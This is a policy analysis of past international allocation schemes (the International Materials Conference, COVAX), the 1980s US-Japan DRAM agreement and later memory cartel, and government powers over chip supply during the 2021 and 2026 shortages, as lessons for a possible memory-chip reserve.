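The Conference looks like the best example of an international allocation that stopped when the shortage did. Its founders meant it to be temporary, and each committee could suspend or dissolve itself once supplies recovered. Zinc allocation, for example, began in the last quarter of 1951 and had stopped by November 1952 because supplies had improved, according to Hansard (1952). Copper remained scarce longer. In March 1952 its price in Belgium was still 42 percent above the level of early 1950, and the committee was still allocating it that November, along with five other materials.

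The committees for wool, cotton, and pulp and paper closed in September 1952. Their closure is weaker evidence because, apart from the emergency newsprint, they had never allocated anything and so had little power to give up. The price of Australian wool had already fallen by almost three-quarters in a year, and a good cotton harvest in 1951 had removed the need for a plan.

The end of the whole Conference is harder to interpret. According to Stricker, it disbanded in 1953, after the United States, its largest member, had spent a year restricting it. Congress cut off the State Department's funding for it while the committees were still allocating six materials, so the easing of shortages was not the only reason the Conference lost support. Its members had also made the Central Group, originally a temporary office, permanent. Perhaps they only wanted to keep the staff together, but the decision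 suggests that some of them expected the Conference to last. This case doesn't show what would have happened if supplies had recovered while a powerful member wanted to go on allocating.

It is also unclear how much the Conference did to end the shortage. Raw material prices began to fall in March 1951, months before the first allocations listed in the Council of Europe report. The report attributes the fall largely to American price controls and slower stockpiling by the US government. The Conference may have calmed buyers simply by existing, as the report suggests, but it did not increase supply much.

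### COVAX

Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran COVAX with the World Health Organization (WHO) and other partners to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly and distribute them. Rich countries could buy through it, and donors paid for doses for lower-income countries. Under WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020), countries would receive doses in proportion to their population until each had enough for 20 percent of its people. If vaccines were still very scarce after that, each country's share would depend on how badly the disease threatened it and how vulnerable it was.

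The first large round of Covid vaccines was enough for about 3.3 percent of the population of the 145 participants, according to Devex. Afghanistan was due about 3 million doses and Namibia about 127,000. An article in Medical Xpress (2021) criticized this formula in June 2021, when India, Nepal and Brazil had far worse outbreaks than most African countries, and argued that doses should go where the disease was doing the most harm.

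Allocating Covid vaccines by need rather than population would probably have saved more lives if officials had known where the next outbreak would be. But outbreaks moved faster than vaccine shipments, and a country that tested few people could appear healthier than it was. Population figures change slowly and are easy to check, but they would be a poor basis for sharing AI accelerators or HBM, because many populous countries have few data centres and no factories that could use loose HBM. A chip scheme would have to measure need in some way, and its auditors would have to check that measure.

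COVAX fell well short of its targets. It originally aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including some 950 million for lower-income countries, according to Gavi. The organisers later cut the overall target to 1.4 billion. By 23 January 2022, COVAX had allocated almost 1.7 billion doses but distributed only 1.03 billion, about half the original target. The distributed doses went disproportionately to poorer countries, as intended.

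Rich countries weakened COVAX by making their own deals with manufacturers and buying much of the early supply, as *Covid-19 Vaccines Global Access (COVAX)* explains. In spring 2021, 46.7 percent of people in Britain had received a first dose, compared with 0.6 percent in Africa, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVAX*. Governments could give money to COVAX and outbid it at the same time. A chip-sharing scheme would face the same problem if its members kept their private five-year contracts with memory makers.

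Export limits made matters worse. COVAX had relied on the Serum Institute of India for many of its early doses, but the Indian government halted most vaccine exports in March 2021 as the country's outbreak grew. The same month, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia under European Union rules. A promise to share is least reliable when the producing country is itself in trouble, because its government then has a strong reason to put its own people first, as India's did.

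An audit of COVAX alone would have missed the contracts and export decisions that caused the harm, as with the American threat over diesel. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) appeared more than a year after COVAX closed. RTI prepared it for Gavi, WHO and two other organisations that had run or supported COVAX, so it is less independent than an audit ordered by the recipients would be.

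### Signs of control

| Scheme | Access depends on unrelated conduct | Main or only route to supply | Outlasts the shortage | Hard to check or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Raw Materials Board | It served one side in a war | Largely, for the Allies | No, it closed soon after the war | Yes, two governments decided |
| International Materials Conference | Communist countries could not join | Yes for American firms, less so for countries | Mostly no | Yes, it offered hearings but no appeal |
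| COVAX | No | Yes for many poor countries, no for rich ones | Yes, by almost two years, but joining was voluntary | Partly: the formula was public, but poorer countries had little say |

COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted by early 2022, but it stayed open until the end of 2023. Staying open gave it little power over countries, because they could by then get doses elsewhere. Recipients depended on it most in 2021, when they had few alternatives. Even then, the rich countries and manufacturers that could withhold doses had more power over recipients than COVAX did.

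These few cases show that an international allocation can end, but not that most do. Even if three randomly chosen schemes had all ended on time, the true rate could be as low as 37 percent, because at that rate all three would still end on time about 5 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). These cases are also not a random sample, since they lasted long enough to produce reports and parliamentary answers, while schemes that collapsed in negotiation left fewer records. A United Nations survey lists other bodies that allocated coal, rubber, tin, hides and textiles in the 1940s, and a fair test would have to include them.

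Food allocation after the Second World War also supports the hopeful reading. According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, an international council that recommended how to divide scarce food cut its commodity committees from a peak of 14 to 5 as shortages ended. Brazil's delegate wanted to end the allocations altogether. But food and metals, like oil, come from many countries, so new supply could end the need for their allocators sooner than the need for a DRAM allocator.

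### What held members in

The wartime Allies cooperated because they were fighting the same enemy, and American companies obeyed the Controlled Materials Plan because the law required it. Members of the International Materials Conference had a weaker obligation, but they had reason to stay because most of them needed materials from abroad, and a country that kept its own materials at home risked losing access to those of others. The United States, for example, had sulphur and molybdenum to sell but imported nickel and cobalt. Exemptions such as Chile's made it easier for reluctant producers to stay.

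COVAX's rich members had no comparable reason to rely on it. They had their own vaccine contracts, and the countries that would get vaccines last had little that the rich members needed in return.

South Korea sells memory chips that others want, but its factories depend on foreign equipment and materials. An agreement that also guaranteed those supplies might give South Korea a reason to share memory when its own companies were short. But the equipment-producing countries could then punish South Korea by threatening to withdraw the guarantee over a dispute unrelated to memory.

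## Records of coordination in the memory-chip trade since 1986

In 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and a shortage followed. From about 1998 to 2002 the leading memory makers secretly fixed prices themselves. Both arrangements relied on detailed figures about costs, sales or customers, much like those an auditor of a chip reserve would want, though neither was meant to share out scarce chips.

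### The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan

Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM in the early 1980s. Demand slumped in 1985, and by the end of that year Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others. Micron, then a small firm in Idaho, accused Japanese makers of dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. The US Commerce Department opened its own case on newer chips and put the fair price about 40 percent above what Japanese makers were charging.

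The trade economist Douglas Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, doubts that Japanese companies were losing money. In Micron's case, the one Japanese company with verifiable figures had earned a profit of more than 8 percent. Japan's share of American purchases of the chip had also fallen from 29 percent in 1983 to under 14 percent in 1985. But heavy duties would stay in force unless the two sides settled, so American negotiators had leverage. They reached a five-year agreement with Japan in July 1986.

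Under the agreement, Japanese exporters reported their sales and costs to the Commerce Department, which set a separate minimum price for each company every quarter. A maker whose chip cost $2 to produce could charge less than a rival whose chip cost $2.50. The first minimums relied on old production data, and by late September the American price of a common chip, the 256K DRAM, had almost doubled. The minimums for the next quarter were lower. Baldwin (1994) also criticises the minimums for ignoring the learning curve in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*. Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience with a product, so a company that prices a new chip according to its expected later costs can appear to be dumping.

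High chip prices only in the United States would have driven computer makers abroad, so Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also monitored the costs and prices of chips exported to other countries. Cheap chips sold elsewhere could also be smuggled into the United States. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them across the American border, with about 25,000 in each car boot.

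MITI had no legal power to order production cuts. It surveyed chip makers and users every quarter, published a forecast of supply and demand, and told companies that it expected their output to match. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut. Companies that ignored such advice risked delays to their export licences. The American chipmakers' association accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages", but Irwin points out that production cuts were a natural result of the higher prices the association had demanded.

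The American side also wanted more sales in Japan. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 percent. The United States treated this as a commitment, while Japan denied having made one. American trade negotiators withheld the letter from other parts of the US government. No auditor could have checked whether Japan was complying, because the two governments disagreed about what the letter meant and would not publish it.

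In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $165 million of that amount to slow progress on market share and the rest to continued dumping in other countries. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased because the punishment persuaded Japanese companies to follow their advice. By November the United States was satisfied that the dumping had stopped. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market passed 20 percent in late 1992, a year after the original deadline.

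### Why memory was short in 1988

The price of a DRAM chip usually falls sharply after its introduction. But the price of the 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, and American buyers complained that they could not get enough chips.

Prices were high partly because computer sales were growing fast. A defence of the agreement in Tech Monitor argued that it was not to blame, since market prices were by then well above the official minimums. But the agreement could still have raised prices by reducing earlier investment, because chipmakers have to decide on new capacity long before they can use it. Baldwin (1990) argues in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the price floor forced them to reduce capacity. Irwin attributes the high prices to both the surge in demand and MITI's production cuts, which had affected investment by 1988.

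Japanese makers may also have learned to hold back output together. MITI intervened less from 1989, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the minimum prices. Irwin cites evidence that the trade restrictions had become a "facilitating practice", something that helps rivals restrain competition without an explicit agreement. EPROMs, another type of memory chip, also had minimum prices but saw no similar jump in price, because American companies still made many of them and Japanese makers had less power over the market. Demand for the two chips may have differed, but the comparison suggests that price floors do more harm when there are few sellers, and today's DRAM market has only three large ones.

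During the shortage, Japanese makers had to ration their American customers. Some Americans suspected revenge for the trade dispute, though Irwin thinks the makers more likely put long-standing customers first. Buyers in other countries had suffered earlier. Singapore complained that the price of DRAM had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and that waits of four to six weeks had grown to as long as three months. Small assembly firms without long-term contracts were hit hardest.

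The agreement was very profitable for the remaining memory makers. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion from one type of DRAM in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Bartl writes in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the deal "crippled" the American electronics industry. That seems too strong, but Irwin cites a rough estimate that one computer manufacturing job was lost for every DRAM job saved. Computer makers formed their own lobby in 1989 and got the price floors removed when the agreement was renewed in 1991.

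In 1989 several American companies, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, also backed a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories. Each investor had to buy a share of the output equal to half its percentage stake, so a company that owned 5 percent would buy 2.5 percent of the chips. The venture collapsed in January 1990 because it had too little money and other big buyers, such as Apple, would not commit to future purchases. Countries that wanted to pool money for memory capacity would need to make binding commitments before the shortage eased and their interest faded.

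### Did the agreement create the Korean memory industry?

Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from 75 percent in 1987 to 20 percent in 2001, while South Korea's rose from 5 to 40 percent, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. The article attributes this shift to the anti-dumping measures. Irwin partly supports this explanation, noting that the high prices of the late 1980s helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover, enter the market faster.

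But the price floors ended in 1991, and South Korea overtook Japan only in 1998. The agreement had also brought Japanese makers large profits that they could have invested in new factories. Baldwin concludes that the price floors harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The agreement probably gave Korean companies an easier start, but their later success must owe a lot to what they and their Japanese rivals did in the 1990s.

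### The GATT ruling on export monitoring

European companies were paying more for Japanese chips because of an agreement their governments had not signed. In October 1986 the European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty at the time. Article XI of the treaty bans most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. Japan replied that it had not restricted exports. It said that MITI had asked companies not to export below cost, that they had no legal duty to comply, and that MITI had never refused a licence because a price was too low.

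The GATT panel ruled in *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors* (1988) that a non-binding request could count as a restriction if companies had sufficient reason to comply and the restraint depended essentially on government action. MITI's requests met both tests. Companies knew that Japan had promised the United States to stop cheap sales and that MITI could trace any such sale to its source. Exporters who failed to report their prices, or lied about them, risked a fine or up to six months in prison, although charging a low price carried no penalty.

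The GATT panel objected to the combination of official requests, compulsory reports, monitoring and production forecasts, which together worked like a formal system of export control. This finding was narrower than Irwin's summary of it as a ruling against the monitoring of export prices. The US negotiator Michael Smith also stressed that the measures broke the rules "in their totality", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*.

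The panel also condemned the delays that monitoring had caused. MITI had been checking prices before it issued export licences, which held up some licences for as long as three months. It had also lowered the licensing threshold from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 per shipment, which almost doubled the number of applications. A chip audit could cause similar delays if shipments had to wait for inspectors to finish their paperwork.

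Japan had already separated its licence and price checks in November 1987, so the office approving licences no longer waited for the office examining prices. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that, after the ruling, Japan decided to collect export prices only after the chips had left the country. But its ambassador still disputed that MITI's forecasts had restricted exports (SUNS, 1988).

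The European Community had somewhere to appeal, unlike recipients under many of the proposed chip schemes. But almost two and a half years passed between its complaint and Japan's announcement of the final change, too long to help a buyer through a shortage. Although the Community had objected to higher prices, in 1989 it made its own agreement with Japan that set minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

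### The price-fixing cartel of 1998–2002

Memory makers later fixed prices without government guidance. The US Justice Department charged that they had discussed prices for particular customers, agreed on what to quote, and exchanged sales figures to check that everyone complied. The checks mattered because each company could gain by secretly undercutting the others.

Samsung paid a $300 million fine in the United States, Hynix (now SK hynix) paid $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). Several executives went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution through a leniency programme, which rewards a company for reporting a cartel and cooperating with investigators.

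In May 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million over the same cartel. Micron had also reported the cartel to the Commission and again paid no fine. The Commission found that competitors had exchanged secret information, mostly in pairs, and used it to coordinate the prices they quoted to large computer makers. They did not need a central office or regular industry-wide meetings to do this.

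### The 2026 lawsuit

American law lets competitors watch one another and respond in the same way as long as they do not agree to do so, so similar behaviour alone does not prove a cartel. Buyers accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting supply from 2016 to 2018, but an appeals court rejected their case in 2022. The buyers had described parallel conduct without the "something more" needed to suggest an agreement, according to Midpage's *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics*.

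A new suit has got further, surviving an attempt to have it dismissed. In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses accused the same three companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. According to VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit*, they argue that at least one maker should have produced more as prices soared, to take customers from the others. The companies call the complaint a "repackaged version" of the one that failed in 2022 (Vickers, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron say US antitrust claims over DRAM repackaged*) and say they made their decisions independently and for sound economic reasons (Gerke, 2026, *Abgesprochene Preise*).

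On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. The companies had compared themselves to hawks watching each other, and she replied that the allegations were more like "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she has not found the companies did anything wrong. They have until 7 December to answer the complaint.

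LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that Wise considered the move to HBM insufficient by itself to support the buyers' argument, because HBM was more profitable when the companies began switching. She gave more weight to the claim that all three signed long-term contracts for HBM while Samsung and SK hynix refused them to major buyers of ordinary DRAM. She also pointed to delayed factories and the companies' decisions, all within one quarter, to stop making DDR4, an older but still widely used type of memory.

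The lawsuit's most important allegation for chip audits is that all three memory makers adopted nearly identical questions in January 2026 for checking customers suspected of hoarding. Wise wrote that this would "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

The companies may have an innocent explanation. Buyers exaggerate their orders in a shortage, so each maker has its own reason to ask who really needs the chips. That would explain why all three began asking, but less well why their questions were so similar. The buyers have not alleged that the makers exchanged the answers, and Wise ruled that the buyers did not need to at this stage. Even if the companies win, the case shows that a check against hoarding can look a lot like preparation for a cartel.

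### How audit data could help rivals collude

A cartel lasts only if its members can catch cheats. Suppose three hypothetical memory makers each earn $10 billion a quarter by holding back output. One of them could earn $14 billion a quarter by secretly producing more, until the others noticed and started a price war that cut everyone's profit to $6 billion a quarter. If they noticed after one quarter, a one-quarter price war would wipe out the cheat's $4 billion gain, but if they took two years to notice, the gain would be $32 billion and the price war would have to last two years to wipe it out.

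An audit that quickly showed each maker's output, stocks and sales to each customer would therefore make cheating on a cartel less attractive. Some of this information is already public, since TrendForce publishes each maker's quarterly revenue. Adding production plans and customer lists would be more dangerous, because rivals would see what a company was about to do and whose business it was trying to win.

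Buyers' data could cause harm even without a cartel. If Samsung knew that a carmaker had only five days' supply of memory left, it could demand a higher price. Governments that collect such figures, as the United States did from chip companies in 2021, therefore need to control who sees them.

Publishing the data late makes it less useful to a cartel. Japan did something similar when it began collecting export prices after shipment, although its aim was to comply with GATT. But if a hospital learned six months later that an allocator had wrongly refused it chips, it would have gone without them in the meantime. An auditor could solve part of this problem by seeing the figures immediately and publishing them later.

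Combining companies' figures also hides detail, though less well when there are only a few companies. Suppose three makers agreed to keep their output at 40, 35 and 25 units, for a published total of 100, and the smallest secretly raised its output to 30. The total would rise to 105, and each of the others would know that somebody had cheated, but not who. If there were only two makers, the honest one would know that the other had cheated.

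In 1996 the US antitrust agencies said they would not normally object to health-care providers sharing price and wage data if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because they thought it too permissive. A worldwide DRAM statistic would not meet even those conditions, because Samsung and SK hynix each have more than a quarter of the market.

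Combined figures are also of little use to a recipient checking whether it was treated fairly. A report that car companies received 10 percent of a reserve's chips would not show that one of them had received nothing. The emergency oil treaty allows a similar loss of detail by exempting individual sales and customer lists.

A neutral body could hold the full records and publish only its conclusions. It could tell a carmaker that the allocator had followed its rule without revealing anyone else's order. The carmaker would have to trust the body's judgement, though cryptographic methods that prove facts about individual orders without revealing them might reduce that need.

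MITI's record shows why keeping companies' figures confidential would not be enough. Japan described the ministry to the GATT panel as "neutral and objective", and said its monitoring helped to "stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating". Such reassurance can hold a cartel together even if no company sees another's books. A neutral data holder should therefore have no role in setting output or prices, and should not tell chipmakers whether their rivals are holding back. These limits would make it less useful for planning, because chipmakers deciding whether to build a factory have a legitimate reason to want a forecast of everyone else's production.

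## Government powers over chip supply in the shortages of 2021 and 2026

An international allocator would need powers that some governments already have at home. American and EU officials can demand data from chip companies, and in an emergency they can order a factory to serve one customer before another. They have collected data on commercial chips, but they do not appear to have ordered anyone to supply memory in the shortage of 2026. The most forceful recent intervention came in 2025, when the Dutch government took powers over the chipmaker Nexperia to protect Europe's supply. Within days, China had blocked much of that supply.

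### The American data request of 2021

In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the chip supply chain for figures on their stocks, orders and deliveries. The request was voluntary, according to ITPro's *US companies have less than a five-day supply of semiconductors*. But the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she might have to compel companies that did not answer.

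The department wanted chipmakers to name each product's three largest customers and give each customer's share of sales. A customer could use such a list to see which customers were getting better treatment. South Korean officials objected that the questions covered trade secrets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, promised not to disclose its customers' confidential data. Several large chipmakers answered but left out the customer details.

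The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. The department was still pressing companies that had not replied or had given little detail. The five-day stock figure that Nadaner and Gray cited comes from these responses. It is the median for only the chips that buyers found hardest to get, so it does not mean that American factories were that short of chips in general. Replying was also voluntary, and companies in trouble probably had more reason to do so.

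The answers showed that the worst shortages were in older types of chip, such as the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices, and that the main cause was too little wafer capacity. A two- or three-week closure at a foreign chip plant could stop an American factory that held only three to five days' stock. The department planned to bring together the makers and users of the scarcest chips, and to look into unusually high prices.

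The U.S. Department of Commerce also used the results to press Congress for $52 billion in chip funding, in *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need for Congress to Pass U.S. Innovation*. The funding may have been justified, but an agency that collects companies' figures while asking for a budget has a reason to stress the alarming ones. The staff of a chip reserve would have a similar reason if their jobs depended on the shortage they were measuring.

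### Priority-rated orders in the United States

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can give a contract a priority rating. With a few exceptions, a supplier must accept a rated order and, if it cannot deliver everything on time, fill that order before unrated ones. The rating passes down the supply chain, so a company that makes radios under a rated contract uses the same rating to buy its chips. Military agencies routinely place such orders.

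A rating moves an order up the queue without adding to supply. Suppose a factory makes 100 crates of memory a month and has promised 80 to a cloud company and 20 to a laptop maker. A medical supplier then places a rated order for 10 crates. The factory must fill that order first, but it can choose whose delivery to cut. It could take all 10 crates from the laptop maker, which would lose half its supply. The laptop maker could not win damages, because the act protects suppliers that break a contract to comply.

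The government can also control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, but the test is stricter. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing serious hardship to civilian buyers.

Congress defined national defence broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, so memory for ambulance radios would probably qualify but memory for games consoles would not. But officials who see AI as vital to national security could use the same power to put data centres first, and buyers who had asked for help competing with the data centres would then be worse off.

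Geography also limits the act, which binds companies in the United States. Samsung and SK hynix make their DRAM in South Korea and China, and Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. The US government could pressure Micron as an American company, but the countries where it makes the chips might object.

The effects of priority orders can still spread beyond American borders. In 2021 the US government used priority ratings to supply American vaccine makers. The head of the Serum Institute of India, on which COVAX depended, publicly appealed to President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials replied that there was no embargo. They were legally correct, but foreign customers had to wait behind the rated American orders. Nobody could have predicted the size of that effect from the act's wording.

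### The EU Chips Act of 2023

The EU has similar tools, but most are available only after its member governments vote to declare a crisis. According to the text of the 2023 act on EUR-Lex, a crisis requires significant shortages caused by serious disruptions in the supply chain or serious obstacles to trade. The shortages must also be preventing the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products badly enough to seriously harm critical sectors.

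The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults a board of national representatives and then proposes the crisis stage to the Council, where governments vote. Approval normally requires 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and governments can renew it repeatedly while the conditions hold. The emergency measures end when it lapses.

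During a crisis, the Commission can require chip companies to report their production capacity and any disruptions. As a last resort, it can require some factories to fill a critical sector's order first, at a fair price. If at least two countries ask, it can also buy chips on behalf of the countries that want to take part.

The priority orders apply mainly to factories that have a special EU status or that agreed to accept such orders in return for public money. None of the three big DRAM makers produces DRAM in the EU, so the Commission could not use these orders to get memory from them. A buyer must also have taken suitable precautions before the shortage, so a carmaker that had run down its stocks could not count on getting an order.

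The act also lets the Commission impose priority orders on a chipmaker in the EU if a foreign government has already done so and critical sectors suffer badly. Two governments could then both demand that the same factory fill their orders first. The act protects the company against claims for broken contracts, but it does not settle which government's orders take priority.

Joint buying could create a shared stock, or even a shared right to capacity, because the Commission may finance production in exchange for priority access to the output. But the act has no formula for dividing the chips, so the participating countries would have to negotiate one during the crisis, when each would know how much it stood to lose.

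The Council does not appear to have declared a crisis in 2026, and the memory shortage does not fit the definition of one well. It is unclear whether a surge in demand counts as a disruption when memory shipments are still growing. More expensive laptops would almost certainly not count as serious harm to a critical sector, though a shortage of memory for medical equipment might.

### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

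The European Commission proposed a replacement in June 2026. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that officials had only a partial view of the market because data on chip supply were fragmented and sensitive. The replacement would keep the crisis vote and the emergency tools much the same. It would mainly change what the Commission could do before a crisis.

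Companies can currently decline the Commission's questions until the Council has declared a crisis. Under the proposal, they would have to answer once the Commission had become aware of a risk of serious disruption and had consulted the board. The requirement would apply to any company in the chip supply chain that sells in the EU, including Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The Commission could fine a company up to €300,000 for giving late or misleading answers deliberately or through gross negligence. Micron took in roughly that much from DRAM every minute in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would not persuade a memory maker to reveal anything it badly wanted to hide.

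Companies could avoid individual requests by joining a shared data platform, which would model the supply chain and warn its members about weak points. Members would see combined figures that nobody could trace to a single company. Only companies that count as domestic could join, so the big memory makers would presumably still face individual requests.

The current act requires a chip company in the EU to tell the Commission if another government makes a request for information like the American one of 2021, so that the Commission can ask for similar information. The proposal would require the company to give the Commission whatever it had given the foreign government. The Commission could share companies' data with foreign authorities only in combined form and under a confidentiality agreement.

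Its most important new power over chip users concerns stockpiles. The Commission could name a sector as "risk-prone" and recommend precautions. If companies in that sector did not do enough, it could require them to act, for example by finding a second supplier or holding a stock of specified chips. The American proposal to spread stocks among chip users is similar, but Ford would reward companies with a tax credit rather than oblige them.

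Like Ford's tax credit, compulsory stocks could make a shortage worse if they took effect at the wrong time. A sector that had to build up 60 days' extra stock within a year would need to buy about 16 percent more chips than it used that year. The European Commission complains that supply worries have led European companies to hold larger inventories, which discourages investment. The proposal also does not specify when a company could draw on a compulsory stock, so a later rule would have to.

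| | Defense Production Act | EU Chips Act of 2023 | Chips Act 2.0, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The president or an agency acting for the president | The Council, on the Commission's proposal | The Council for crisis tools, the Commission for earlier data requests and compulsory stocks |
| Test | National defence, broadly defined | Serious harm to critical sectors | The same for crisis tools, evidence of risk for earlier measures |
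| Who must fill priority orders | Companies in the United States | Mainly factories with EU status or public support | Much the same |
| End date | Congress has to renew most powers periodically | 12 months, renewable | The same for crisis tools, no fixed end for compulsory stocks |

Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the new law by early December 2026, so the 2023 act remained in force. Parliament's industry committee is handling the proposal. The European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) reports that an appraisal by Parliament's researchers found that the Commission's impact assessment lacked operational objectives and should have explained the limits of its data more fully. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) criticises the 2023 act mainly for concentrating on huge factories and neglecting design, packaging, materials and demand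 from industry.

The public argument in December was mostly about money. On 2 December a committee representing Europe's regions asked for a separate chip budget and faster permits, according to OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The Commission wants to pay for the programme from a broader fund that also covers defence research.

### Nexperia

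Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that typically cost a few cents each and that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its headquarters are in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and sent the majority to southern China for packaging, so neither Europe nor China could produce most of the finished chips alone.

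On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law it had never used. For up to a year, the order let the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, block or reverse decisions at Nexperia that might harm supply. The company could keep producing but could not move assets or change its management without permission. A few days later, at the request of other managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

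The Dutch ministry said it had found serious failures in Nexperia's management. It feared that knowledge and production capacity would leave Europe, and that chips would then be unavailable in an emergency. Wingtech called the order excessive interference driven by geopolitical bias. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

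On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. Chinese officials blamed the Netherlands for interfering in a company's internal affairs and disrupting the supply chain. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, while European carmakers warned that they might soon have to halt assembly lines. Carmakers could not easily switch suppliers, because they have to test and approve even a very cheap part before using it.

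China relaxed the ban in November, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November. These steps did not fully restore supply, because the company's European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in a dispute over payment and control.

The Dutch government's order gave the minister power over Nexperia but not over the packaging plant in China, where carmakers depended on the company most. The best defence of the government is that if it had waited for clearer proof, the capacity might have left before it could act. That may be right, because nobody can observe what Wingtech would otherwise have done. The European Commission now lists Nexperia among the shocks that exposed Europe's weakness in chips.

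Each government used something it controlled to influence people outside the original dispute. Access to chips in Mexico came to depend on who managed a company in Nijmegen, which closely matches the first sign of control. An audit could have checked whether Karremans stayed within his order and how many chips left China, but it would not have kept Honda's factory running.

### The fight over memory in 2026

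In June 2026, a coalition of trade associations representing American chip users warned the Trump administration that AI data centres were taking so much memory that cars, medical devices, broadband equipment and even government contracts could suffer (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). The associations wanted more factories, trade agreements with allies and fewer regulatory obstacles. They also asked the government to work with memory makers and large buyers to ensure an adequate supply for industries other than AI.

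SEMI, the trade group through which the big three memory makers lobbied against intervention, in effect replied on 1 July with a letter to four cabinet secretaries, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). SEMI agreed about factories, trade agreements and regulation, but warned against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions". The disagreement was therefore over the chips that factories were already making.

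SEMI pointed out that memory makers were investing heavily, and expected them to spend $52 billion on equipment for their main type of factory in 2026, 29 percent more than in 2025, and $57 billion in 2027. That is evidence that high prices attract investment, as defenders of the market would predict. But the investment does little to help a company that needs memory before the new factories open.

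SEMI also wrote that memory makers were using long-term contracts and "structural allocations to critical end sectors" to manage the shortage. So the makers already decide which sectors count as critical, by rules that outsiders cannot see. SEMI objected to the government making such decisions, and its members profit from the current system. Officials might well do worse, since they know less about the chips and have elections to win, but voters and courts can hold them at least partly accountable.

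One of SEMI's smaller suggestions, faster approval of medical devices that use newer types of memory, would help without taking chips from anyone. Device makers often need regulatory approval before they can change a component, which ties them to older memory that the big chipmakers are abandoning. If regulators could safely speed up approval, device makers would have more suppliers to choose from.

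In August The New York Times reported on requests for the government to invoke the Defense Production Act over memory chips. Trump had already invoked the act for munitions. In a memo dated 11 June, he found that production bottlenecks might threaten national defence and authorised the Pentagon to seek voluntary agreements with industry, according to Jones, Stone and Chiacu in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*. By early December there was no sign that he had done the same for commercial memory, or that the government had ordered memory makers to serve particular civilian buyers.

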